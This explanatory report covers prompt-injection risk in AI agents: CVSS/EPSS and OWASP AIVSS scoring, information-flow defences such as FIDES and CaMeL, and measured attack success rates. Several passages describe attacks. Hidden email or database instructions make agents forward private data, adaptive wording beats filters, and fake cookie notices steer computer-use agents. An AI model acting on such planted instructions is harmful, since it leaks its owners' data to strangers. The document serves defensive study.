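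More recent figures on Empirical Security's website are similar for CVSS. A threshold of 7 takes 50.5% effort and covers 76.8% of exploited flaws, while a threshold of 9 takes 14.4% effort and covers 40.4%. A company that picked flaws at random would on average get coverage equal to its effort. By these figures, the threshold of 7 is about 1.5 times as good as chance, the threshold of 9 about 2.8 times, and EPSS v4 about 12 times. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports 93% coverage for EPSS, against 37% for a CVSS threshold of 9 with the same effort. Neither company is neutral, because Empirical Security helped create EPSS and sells prediction models, and Cyentia supported the development of version 4.

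The first version of EPSS did much better than CVSS, though it used only 16 variables so that people could run it in a spreadsheet. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, tested several systems on attacks from December 2022, setting each one's threshold at its best balance of efficiency and coverage. The first version had an efficiency of 43% and a coverage of 31.1%. CVSS had almost the same coverage, 32.3%, but an efficiency of only 6.5%. This fits Dawes's view that choosing the right variables matters most. The third version, with around 1,500 variables, reached an efficiency of 78.5% and a coverage of 67.8%. Its machine learning can detect features that matter only in combination, so its accuracy is not evidence for simple addition.

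An independent test from November 2026 produced less favorable results for both systems. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed the scores that flaws had 30 days after publication and used each system to select 5% of the flaws. They checked which flaws the US government added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities over the next 180 days.

| Flaws published | Later added to the catalogue | In the CVSS selection | In the EPSS selection |
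|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 40 of 38,368 | 5 | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 of 15,141 | 4 | 3 |

A random selection would have included about two of the 40. EPSS therefore had a substantial advantage in 2025, but both systems together still missed 21 of the 40. The 2026 figures are too small to show which system is better. These results probably differ from the developers' own partly because of the choice of flaws. Martinuz and Ceravolo looked only at recent flaws and excluded those already in the catalogue, whereas the developers also counted old flaws with a long record of attacks. The test used version 4 of EPSS throughout. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* describes version 5, released on 15 June 2026, as a 23% improvement.

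The same test exposed a problem with using CVSS to rank flaws. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws shared a score of 9.8, but only 1,678 of the 1,919 places were available to them. Publication date decided which of them were included. A different tie-break could have raised the CVSS total from 5 to 9 or lowered it to 3. A 0-to-10 score with one decimal place has at most 101 values, so it can leave a long list nearly as unordered as a yes-or-no rule does.

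EPSS is accurate because its developers have data on attacks. Every month they collect evidence of exploitation for about 12,000 flaws, and they can check their predictions against it. Developers of a scoring system for agents have no comparable data. This makes Dawes's case for equal weights more attractive, but it also means nobody can tell how well those weights work.

### How AIVSS works

AIVSS is OWASP's attempt at such a system. OWASP released the current version, 0.8, on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS is based on the idea that an agent's features amplify the harm from an ordinary flaw. The assessor first scores the flaw with CVSS 4.0, which separates harm to the compromised system from harm to other systems it can reach. The assessor then scores the agent on ten factors, each at 0, 0.5 or 1.

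The table summarises the two ends of each scale. The last column is a fairly lenient scoring of the inbox assistant, assuming it keeps full logs, has no memory and sends only routine replies.

| Factor | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Inbox assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is always in the loop | Acts alone in production or critical systems | 0.5 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad and powerful | 0.5 |
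| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural-language prompts drive its actions | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Follows fixed rules | Varies widely, with weak guards | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory across sessions | 0 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Can take on other roles as it runs | 0 |
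| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Static configuration | Can alter its tools or run code it has written | 0 |
| Factor sum | | | 3.0 |

Two formulas produce the final score:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP recommends 0.97 by default because prompt injections are often plain language and attackers can use AI to turn a description into a working exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection, and 0.67 for strong protection. The assessor rounds the result to one decimal place. Scores of 9.0 or higher are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 are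 High, 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 are Low.

If f is the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier, the score before mitigation can also be written as

10 − (10 − CVSS) × (1 − f).

The agent's features therefore close a fraction f of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. The result can't exceed 10, and before mitigation it can't fall below the CVSS score.

Version 0.5 lacked this second safeguard. It took the plain average of the CVSS score and the factor sum before applying the multipliers, so a flaw in an agent with few agentic features could score lower than its CVSS score alone. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of an agent payment protocol, used that version, and in one case a CVSS score of 8.9 became an AIVSS score of 6.3. The inbox assistant with a CVSS score of 9.3 would get 6.0 (Medium) under the old formula, compared with 9.5 (Critical)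 under the new one.

### Scoring the inbox assistant

The score depends heavily on the CVSS figure at the start. Suppose an assessor gives the stranger's email a CVSS score of 5.3. The uplift is then

(10 − 5.3) × 0.30 × 0.97 = 1.37,

and the total without mitigation is 6.7. With strong mitigation it falls to 4.5. Both scores are Medium, even though the assistant has the lethal trifecta.

A CVSS score of 5.3 is arguably too low for this attack, since OWASP gives the same score to a logging fault that exposes no private data. A fairer test of the method might use 9.3, which OWASP gives to an attack over the internet that requires no privileges or user action and takes over the victim's system completely.

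| | CVSS 5.3 | CVSS 9.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Weak or no mitigation (1.00) | 6.7, Medium | 9.5, Critical |
| Partial mitigation (0.83) | 5.5, Medium | 7.9, High |
| Strong mitigation (0.67) | 4.5, Medium | 6.4, Medium |

With the higher starting score and no mitigation, the assistant counts as dangerous under both AIVSS and the trifecta. But the agent factors add only 0.2 to the AIVSS score, and the rest comes from the assessor's CVSS answers. Those answers can vary widely, as OWASP's own examples show. One attack through injected instructions has a CVSS score of 9.4 because it ends with an agent infecting internal systems, while another has a score of 2.1 because it only makes an assistant's answers less accurate.

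Small judgements about the factors can also affect the score. A stricter assessor might give the assistant 1 for autonomy, since nobody approves its replies, and 0.5 for persistence, since it remembers earlier steps within a session. That would raise the factor sum to 4.0, and with a CVSS score of 5.3 the result would be 7.1, or High.

### Combinations in an additive score

The ten factors do not interact. With a CVSS score of 5.3 and the default multiplier, each extra half point on any factor adds 0.23 to the score before mitigation, whatever else the agent can do. No factor directly covers whether the agent has access to private data or reads text from strangers, so an assessor has to account for both through the CVSS answers.

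The effect is clearest if the owner removes the sending tool, which also removes the assistant's power to act alone. The scores for tools and autonomy both drop to 0, and the factor sum falls from 3.0 to 2.0. If the CVSS score stays at 9.3, the AIVSS score only falls from 9.5 to 9.4, even though the trifecta is gone. A careful assessor would also lower the CVSS score, because the attacker can no longer receive the data. The result would then be sensible, but only because the assessor had already worked out how the capabilities combine.

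OWASP itself uses a combination of capabilities to explain why agents need a new score. In its example, a passive reporting tool is vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database query. The flaw is dangerous there, with a CVSS score of 8.0. OWASP calls the same flaw "catastrophic" in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email the data to a competitor on its own, and says that this amplification raises the severity from High to Critical.

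The formula doesn't guarantee this. Full marks for autonomy, tools and language, which come closest to the abilities in the example, give a factor sum of 3.0 and a final score of 8.6, which is still High. To reach Critical, the agent needs a factor sum of at least 5.0. It could get the missing points from poor logging and long-term memory, but it needs neither to email the database to a competitor.

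The mitigation factor causes a different problem by capping the score. OWASP set the minimum factor at 0.67 because it doubts that any protection can remove the remaining risk entirely. But at that minimum, a finding of 10.0 drops to 6.7, so no finding with strong mitigation can be rated above Medium. With partial mitigation the cap is 8.3, which rules out Critical.

Whether this matters depends on what counts as strong mitigation. OWASP requires protections to be validated and to work consistently under real conditions, and it tells assessors to assume mitigation is weak unless they can show otherwise. A filter that attackers can get around by rewording an email shouldn't qualify. A hard block on outgoing data might, but it would also remove one leg of the trifecta, so the score would fall and the combination rule would no longer apply. The two approaches conflict when an assessor gives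 0.67 to a protection that leaves all three legs in place. OWASP describes the value as provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their protections work.

### What the numbers allow

OWASP warns that its scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank findings without measuring the distance between them. The step from 5 to 6 need not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore tells users not to average scores across findings. An agent with one finding at 9.5 and four at 2.0 would average 3.5, which is Low, and this average would hide the one finding that could empty the mailbox. The same reasoning casts some doubt on the factor sum, which adds ten ratings as if half a point meant the same on every scale.

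OWASP also says users should treat scores within the same band as equivalent, which limits the value of AIVSS for ranking. In OWASP's ten worked examples, the CVSS scores alone give three Critical findings, three High, three Medium and one Low. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High. A team that followed the guidance would have no basis for ranking the seven Critical findings. Only one pair of findings changes order in these examples, although OWASP says amplification can change the order significantly. The examples describe highly capable agents with no mitigation, so the scores on a company's real list would probably be more spread out.

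In a December 2025 survey, AIVSS contributors rated the ten main agent risks fairly similarly, with averages spanning only 31% of the scale. OWASP concludes that the risks are closely interdependent and that this supports a score with many factors. Interdependence could equally be a reason not to add the factors separately.

OWASP recommends that a committee of security, privacy and engineering staff use both the scores and its own judgement to classify each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk. Such a committee could refuse the inbox assistant despite its score of 6.7. OWASP is also working on decision trees, and CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, hosts a decision table for them. OWASP asks assessors to consider how tools and workflows might together create risks that none of them creates alone, but the formula has no term for these risks, and OWASP doesn't name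 any combination that should stop a release.

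## The case for tracing data flows instead of counting capabilities

A list of capabilities shows what an agent's tools could do together, but not what the program around the model allows. Suppose two inbox assistants have the same tools for reading new mail, searching the mailbox and sending messages, so an assessor who counts the legs of the trifecta flags both. In the first, the program carries out every call the model requests. In the second, the program tracks where each piece of text came from and won't send the contents of a message to anyone who wasn't a party to it. A stranger's hidden instruction may fool the model in both assistants, but only the first will forward the owner's password reset emails to the stranger.

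Researchers who trace data flows therefore treat the three legs as a warning. In their view, the danger is a path from untrusted text to private data and then to an outlet, and the agent can keep all its tools if something reliably blocks that path. Meta's one-way switch relies on similar reasoning, since it depends on the order of the agent's steps. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a policy for coding agents that applies only when a tool call would complete the trifecta. An agent that works only on public code, or only on private code, can finish its task without asking anyone.

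### Toxic flow analysis

A toxic flow is a sequence of tool calls that carries untrusted instructions or private data to a place where they do harm. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, published a method for finding such sequences before an attacker does. The analysis starts by labelling each tool. For the inbox assistant, the labels might look like this:

| Tool | Brings in strangers' text | Returns private data | Can carry data out |
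|---|---|---|---|
| Read new mail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search mailbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send message | No | No | Yes |

The software then builds a graph of the sequences in which the agent could call these tools and searches it for sequences that would break a security rule. It scores these and reports them to the user. Here it would report "read new mail, search mailbox, send message". It should also report "read new mail, send message", because new mail can contain a password-reset link.

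Invariant Labs argues that an analyst has to consider every possible combination of tools, because an agent chooses its steps as it runs. An agent with 20 tools has more than a million combinations, so the analysis requires software. But in an ordinary agent any tool can follow any other, so if the tools' labels cover all three legs, the graph will always contain a bad sequence, and the verdict will be the same as from counting capabilities. The owner can still use the analysis to see which tools to separate, and the scores to help decide which sequence to deal with first.

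The verdicts can differ only if something rules out part of the graph, such as a program that ends the session before the agent can send anything. Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) says the method also uses data from running agents. This data can show which sequences are common, but an attacker may trigger one that never occurs in normal use.

Invariant Labs released the method in July 2025 as a preview in its scanning tool, MCP-scan. That November the consultancy Thoughtworks, in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), rated it "Assess" and called it promising but at an early stage. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) applied similar labels to tools on public MCP servers. Its software sorted the tools by whether they could take in an attacker's text, collect private data or disclose it, then ran them to confirm the results.

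### How labels follow the data

Information-flow control labels the data instead of the tools, and it checks the labels while the agent is running. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. In FIDES, each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of the people allowed to read it.

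When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label. It counts as trusted only if both sources were trusted, and its permitted readers are those who could read both:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

A model's output gets the combined label of everything the model had in front of it, because nobody can tell precisely which parts influenced the answer. Before each tool call, a policy engine outside the model checks the labels. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

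- The agent may take a consequential action only if the request and its details come from trusted data.
- The agent may send data out only if every recipient is among its permitted readers.

In the attack on the inbox assistant, the stranger's email enters the model's input with the label "untrusted". The hidden paragraph then gets the model to search for password resets, which the stranger isn't allowed to read. When the model tries to forward them, the request fails both checks. The checks work even though the attack has completely fooled the model, because the model can't control them or the labels.

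The second policy also catches honest mistakes. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to know the figures yet, has written to ask about them. The agent has read both emails, so its draft reply can go only to people allowed to read both: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The agent can't send it to Marco unless Alex approves.

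These rules would make the assistant nearly useless if its model read everything directly. After one email from a stranger, every later request would be untrusted, and under the first policy the assistant couldn't answer a routine enquiry. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text in variables. The main model receives only a name such as "email 1 body", which it can use to pass the text to a tool without reading it.

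If the agent needs to know what the text says, it can ask a second, quarantined model that has no tools, and it can restrict the form of the answer. Suppose the owner wants the assistant to add meeting requests to a calendar. The quarantined model first answers yes or no when asked whether an email contains a request. If it does, a second query puts the date and participants into another variable, which the assistant passes to the calendar. The stranger can cause a false "yes", but one bit is too little to carry an instruction to the main model.

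### CaMeL's fixed plans

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, goes further by having the main model plan the whole task before the agent reads any outside text. It grew out of a design with two models that Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The planning model sees only this request and turns it into a short program that

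1. fetches the last email,
2. has a quarantined model extract Bob's address from it, and
3. sends the reminder to that address.

An instruction in the email can't add a fourth step, because the planning model never receives the email. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, which was the flaw DeepMind found in Willison's design. To prevent this, CaMeL runs the program in an interpreter that records where each value came from. Because the address came from an email, the interpreter sends the reminder only if the address is already on a trusted list. Otherwise, it prompts the user.

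There are thus two protections, which can fail separately. The fixed plan protects control flow (which tools the agent calls and in what order), and the labels and policies protect data flow (what the agent passes to those tools). FIDES differs mainly in choosing one step at a time, and it hides untrusted results from the planner.

### Security and task completion

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. The table shows results with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attack counts come from runs with planted injections, and the completion rates come from runs without them.

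| | Basic agent | Basic agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| Workspace tasks completed | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel tasks completed | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking tasks completed | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack tasks completed | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks even in the basic agent, and the hidden variables recovered some of the lost usefulness. Without the checks, FIDES let 21 attacks through. With them, it completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the basic agent under the same checks, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. But both checked agents were still much less useful than an unprotected one in every setting except travel, where only FIDES was.

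The zeros exclude three attacks that AgentDojo's own scoring recorded as successful against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues excluded them after inspecting them, partly because their policies permitted some of the actions. They also marked as untrusted every data field that an attack in the benchmark used. The result therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often people would get the labels right.

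*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models, dividing AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and running 949 attacked tasks per model. On average, attacks achieved their goal in 12.9% of attempts without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent ran it. GPT-4.1 improved the most, from 36.1% to 0.5%, while no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL.

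On a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average. With the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points, which suggests it will shrink as models get better at planning ahead. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any data-flow policies, so these figures measure only the effect of the fixed plan. Adding policies could block more attacks, but also more legitimate tasks.

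Open-ended work is harder for both systems. Some of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES fails most of them because its policy forbids following instructions from an untrusted file. Li and Wen (2026), in *AgentDyn*, criticise earlier benchmarks for having too few tasks where the agent must adapt its plan or follow helpful instructions from third parties. Their benchmark has 60 such tasks. According to *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival defence, CaMeL completed none of them.

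Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen seem especially unsuited to a fixed plan, since they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for everything that might appear on the screen. The plans averaged 213 lines of code with about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance.

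An attacker could no longer add steps to these plans, but could still influence which branch the agent took. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie notice so that an agent following a valid plan clicks on it and lands on a malicious website. Data policies help little here because a click at certain coordinates has no fixed meaning. COBRA, a defence described in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), instead checks the agent's web requests and tool calls. It is unclear how such a system could judge free-form text inside an otherwise valid request.

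Most of these tests used fixed attacks, and attackers who adapt have broken many filters. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a small test of one defence (not CaMeL) that enforces its rules outside the model. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before they were adapted to this defence and 2.6% afterwards. By contrast, adapting attacks to defences inside the model had raised their success rate from near zero to over 90%.

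### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Companies often vet tools one at a time, which is easier than analysing a whole agent. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proved that this can't guarantee safety when capabilities are dangerous only together. Start with a set A of capabilities, add whatever they make possible, and repeat until nothing new appears. The result is called the closure of A, written cl(A). If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, A is safe when cl(A) contains nothing from F. Spera's theorem states that there are sets A and B for which

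cl(A) ∩ F = ∅ and cl(B) ∩ F = ∅, but cl(A ∪ B) ∩ F ≠ ∅.

The proof needs only one rule, under which two capabilities that are harmless on their own together produce a forbidden one. A graph in which each arrow means "this capability is enough to obtain that one" can't represent such a rule unless someone adds an artificial node for the pair.

A hypothetical agent with three tools shows how this could happen in practice. One tool reads the owner's mail, including mail from strangers. Another saves notes to a folder, and the third publishes that folder as a web page. None of them sends messages. Two rules describe how they combine:

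- Saving notes and publishing the folder together create an outlet.
- Reading the mail and having an outlet together make a leak possible.

| Tools installed | What the rules add | Leak possible |
|---|---|---|
| Mail and notes | Nothing | No |
| Mail and publishing | Nothing | No |
| Notes and publishing | An outlet | No |
| All three | An outlet, then a leak | Yes |

A reviewer could approve each tool, and even each pair of tools, without noticing the danger. Someone counting the trifecta's capabilities might miss it too, because two of the tools must work together to send data out.

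The theorem supports combination rules at least as much as it supports flow analysis. Spera shows that an agent is unsafe exactly when its capabilities include a minimal unsafe set, one that becomes safe if you remove any member. The lethal trifecta is in effect one such set, which Willison identified from experience. Computing the closure can uncover others. But Spera's model assumes that an agent never loses a capability, so it can't represent Meta's one-way switch. It also takes the rules as given, so someone must already know that the published folder is an outlet.

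Spera found joint dependencies in 42.6% of 900 multi-tool task records from two public benchmarks. This shows that they are common in ordinary work, though not that 42.6% of tasks are dangerous. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, measured harm directly, using agent skills, which are reusable modules that an agent can call on. In one set of tests, a read-only skill found a target and another skill could act on it. Attacks succeeded in up to 33.6% of trials with the skills combined and almost never with either alone. Xie and colleagues define the risk of a path as

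risk = a × q,

where a is the probability that the agent follows the path and q is the probability that this leads to harm. A flow graph shows that a path exists but gives neither number.

CaMeL can also fail when agents are combined. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which an orchestrator agent directed a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL. The user asked the team to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well. The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans, but the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request, including the summary, as a trusted instruction, so its planner added a step to send the email.

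Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that this weakness affects practically any such team with at least one tool that returns untrusted data. They fixed it by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels and using an interpreter to keep tool results out of the instruction channel. In their tests, no attack succeeded against the revised system, multi-CaMeL. Task completion on the professional tasks fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

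### Who assigns the labels

All of these methods depend on someone labelling data or tools correctly. In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. Microsoft acknowledges in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) that FIDES treats any unlabelled tool as trusted and public. A developer who forgets to label a tool that reads mail from strangers therefore gets no protection from it and no warning. Microsoft is considering the opposite default, which would be safer but would interrupt more tasks.

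One way to reduce the work is to label tools instead of individual pieces of data. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a gateway between an agent and its tools that uses only two levels of confidentiality, high and low. If an agent has read a public bug report, the gateway won't let it open a private code repository. A single label doesn't work for a tool that opens both public and private files, so either the tool has to report which kind it has opened or the developer has to split it in two. Ntousakis calls manual labelling the main limitation of the system.

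Some labels can come from information that already exists. GitHub's MCP server can now label everything from a public repository as public and untrusted, and everything from a private one as private and trusted. Microsoft proposes treating results from tools that require a login as private, and results from tools that reach the open internet as untrusted. A mailbox is less convenient to label because a stranger's email is both private and untrusted. The owner can safely give all mail both labels, but then the assistant has to do most of its reading through the quarantined model.

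The policies also take work. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI, but he was nervous about any system that requires users to think about security policies. If the policies are too strict, users will face constant requests for approval and may start approving them without reading them.

### What a graph can miss

Another objection is that a language model can pass on information in ways that a flow graph doesn't record. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which a model rewrites "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" as "Improved login security". A system that recognises confidential text by the project's name would not recognise the rewritten version as confidential.

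Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe two further routes. Untrusted text can change which tool the agent chooses without appearing in the call, and it can stay in the agent's memory and influence a later session. Their system, NeuroTaint, examines an agent's logs for all three kinds of influence. To test whether a web page affected a decision, for instance, it replaces the page with neutral text and checks whether the agent would still have made the same call. On a benchmark of 400 scenarios that they built around these flows, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and a version of FIDES scored 0.522, on a measure that penalises missed flows and false alarms and where 1 is perfect.

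That comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, which is meant to block dangerous calls, not to establish what caused them. In Costa and colleagues' design, a model's output inherits the labels of everything it has read. Paraphrasing doesn't remove the label, and a tool call the model chooses after reading an untrusted page is also treated as untrusted. This causes false alarms, because output that the page didn't affect gets the label too. Memory is a more serious gap, because the labels are lost between sessions unless the developer stores them with the agent's notes. NeuroTaint does store them, but it analyzes logs afterward, so it can detect a leak but not prevent it.

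FIDES also deliberately leaves one gap open. Suppose an agent books a public meeting room only if a private email mentions a merger. Anyone who can see the bookings learns something about the email, although no text from it has left the mailbox. Costa and colleagues say that closing this gap would essentially mean banning all publicly visible actions after the agent has read anything private. They consider that too restrictive and accept the leak as a compromise between security and usability.

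Trusted data can also mislead an agent. In another of Xie and colleagues' tests, an earlier skill produced advice or audit findings, and the agent treated them as permission. Risky approvals rose from 15.7% to 27.0% without any planted instruction. Labels for trust and confidentiality wouldn't catch this if the owner had correctly labelled the audit skill as trusted.

### Users who combine their own tools

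Willison's rule was meant for people who connect tools from different suppliers. Flow analysis is hardest for them because they rarely know what each tool does with data and can't rewrite the program around the model. MCP-scan helps a little. A user can run it with one command to check the tools installed in applications such as Cursor and Claude Desktop for possible toxic flows, but still has to decide what to disconnect.

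Actual enforcement is less accessible. GitHub's command-line coding agent has an experimental setting that tracks labels, but its built-in policies cover only selected tools from GitHub's own server. Microsoft offers an open-source gateway for other servers, but someone has to describe each tool's output format, write a function that passes on the labels, and write or choose a policy. A company's security team could do that for its main tools, but few private users will. Willison published his advice to avoid the trifecta two months after praising CaMeL, and the two positions are compatible. If an assessor can confirm that a program outside the model blocks the path, the presence of all three capabilities need not decide the assessment. For a home-made agent, though, the assessor usually has only the list of tools to go on.

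## The case for relaxing the rule when models resist attack or people approve actions

An agent's list of tools doesn't show how often attacks on it succeed. AI developers have begun to measure this, and their newest models resist far more attacks than those of a year ago. Some people conclude that an agent with all three legs can now be safe enough to run on its own. When Anthropic published test results for its coding agent in August 2026, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have called the article "defeating the lethal trifecta", Willison reports.

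### What a ban costs

A coding agent often reads public packages and bug reports, works on private code, and needs the internet to install software and submit its changes. If the owner removes one of these abilities, they give up some of the agent's usefulness every day, whereas a leak happens only if somebody attacks and the attack works.

Suppose strangers plant 200 instructions a year where an agent will read them. If 1% of them work, the agent leaks data about twice a year. If 0.01% work, it leaks data about once in 50 years. The trifecta rule treats both agents alike, although an owner might reasonably accept the second agent's risk for a mailbox that holds only lunch orders.

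Supporters of this view also rely on safeguards around the model, such as a scanner for planted instructions and a check on each action. Anthropic tested a browsing agent against a program that adapts its attacks and gets 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. With the smaller Sonnet 4.5, the improved safeguards cut the rate from 13.8% to 1.9%, a larger reduction than switching to Opus without them would have achieved.

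### Recent test results

The table shows results from developers' system cards, which describe a new model's safety testing, and from the outside testers Gray Swan and Trajectory Labs. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the next three rows, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) covers the last three.

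| Agent | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 and 200 | 17.8% and 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with safeguards | Same | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
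| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | Trajectory Labs, coding agents | 10 in each of 72 scenarios | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review | Same | Same | 5.83% |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | Same | Same | 0% |

The percentages for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are the chance that an attacker has broken through by the stated attempt, whereas those from the Trajectory Labs test are the share of all attempts that worked.

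The setting can affect an agent's resistance to attack more than the model does. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding environment, but attacks usually succeeded when it operated a computer through the screen. An owner can't assume that a good result for a coding agent also applies to an inbox assistant.

Newer models seem at least as resistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

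But a new model can also be worse at resisting attacks. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking injections, and criticises Anthropic for reporting such declines under a reassuring headline. An owner therefore needs new test results whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Why more attempts give higher rates

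Attackers got past Opus 4.5 only 4.7% of the time with one attempt but 63% of the time with 100, partly because one success is enough.

If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and more than 99% within 100. The measured rates are lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. For example, if each attempt had an 8% chance in 60% of scenarios and no chance in the rest, the success rates would be 4.8% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 60% for 100, which is close to what Gray Swan measured.

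If this explanation is right, the rate after many attempts approximates the share of situations in which a patient attacker eventually succeeds. That rate is more useful for the inbox assistant, because a stranger can easily send 100 emails. The one-attempt rate is more relevant if a failed attack alerts the owner, who can then block the sender.

Published rates can also hide this difference. Anthropic's 1.4% for the browsing agent is the share of attacks that succeeded, and the attacker had up to 100 attempts in each environment. That rate could result from one or two successes in every environment or from many successes in a few.

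### Attackers who adapt

A test with thousands of attempts can still underestimate the risk if it only uses known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They tuned their attacks to each defence. In the automated attacks, a program tried a wording, scored the result and used the score to choose the next wording. More than 500 people also took part in an online attack competition.

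| Type of defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Adds instructions, markers or reminders to the model's input | Over 95% for all three |
| Training (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% for the first two, 96% for MetaSecAlign |
| Filtering (Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard) | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
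| Secret checks (Data Sentinel, MELON) | Runs a hidden test that attackers aren't supposed to know about | Every case for Data Sentinel, up to 95% for MELON |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers from a model. The other defences address prompt injection. Fixed attacks had succeeded only 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

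Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office messages. Some presented the harmful action as a step company policy required before the agent could finish the user's task. A filter that flagged such messages would also flag a lot of legitimate mail. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

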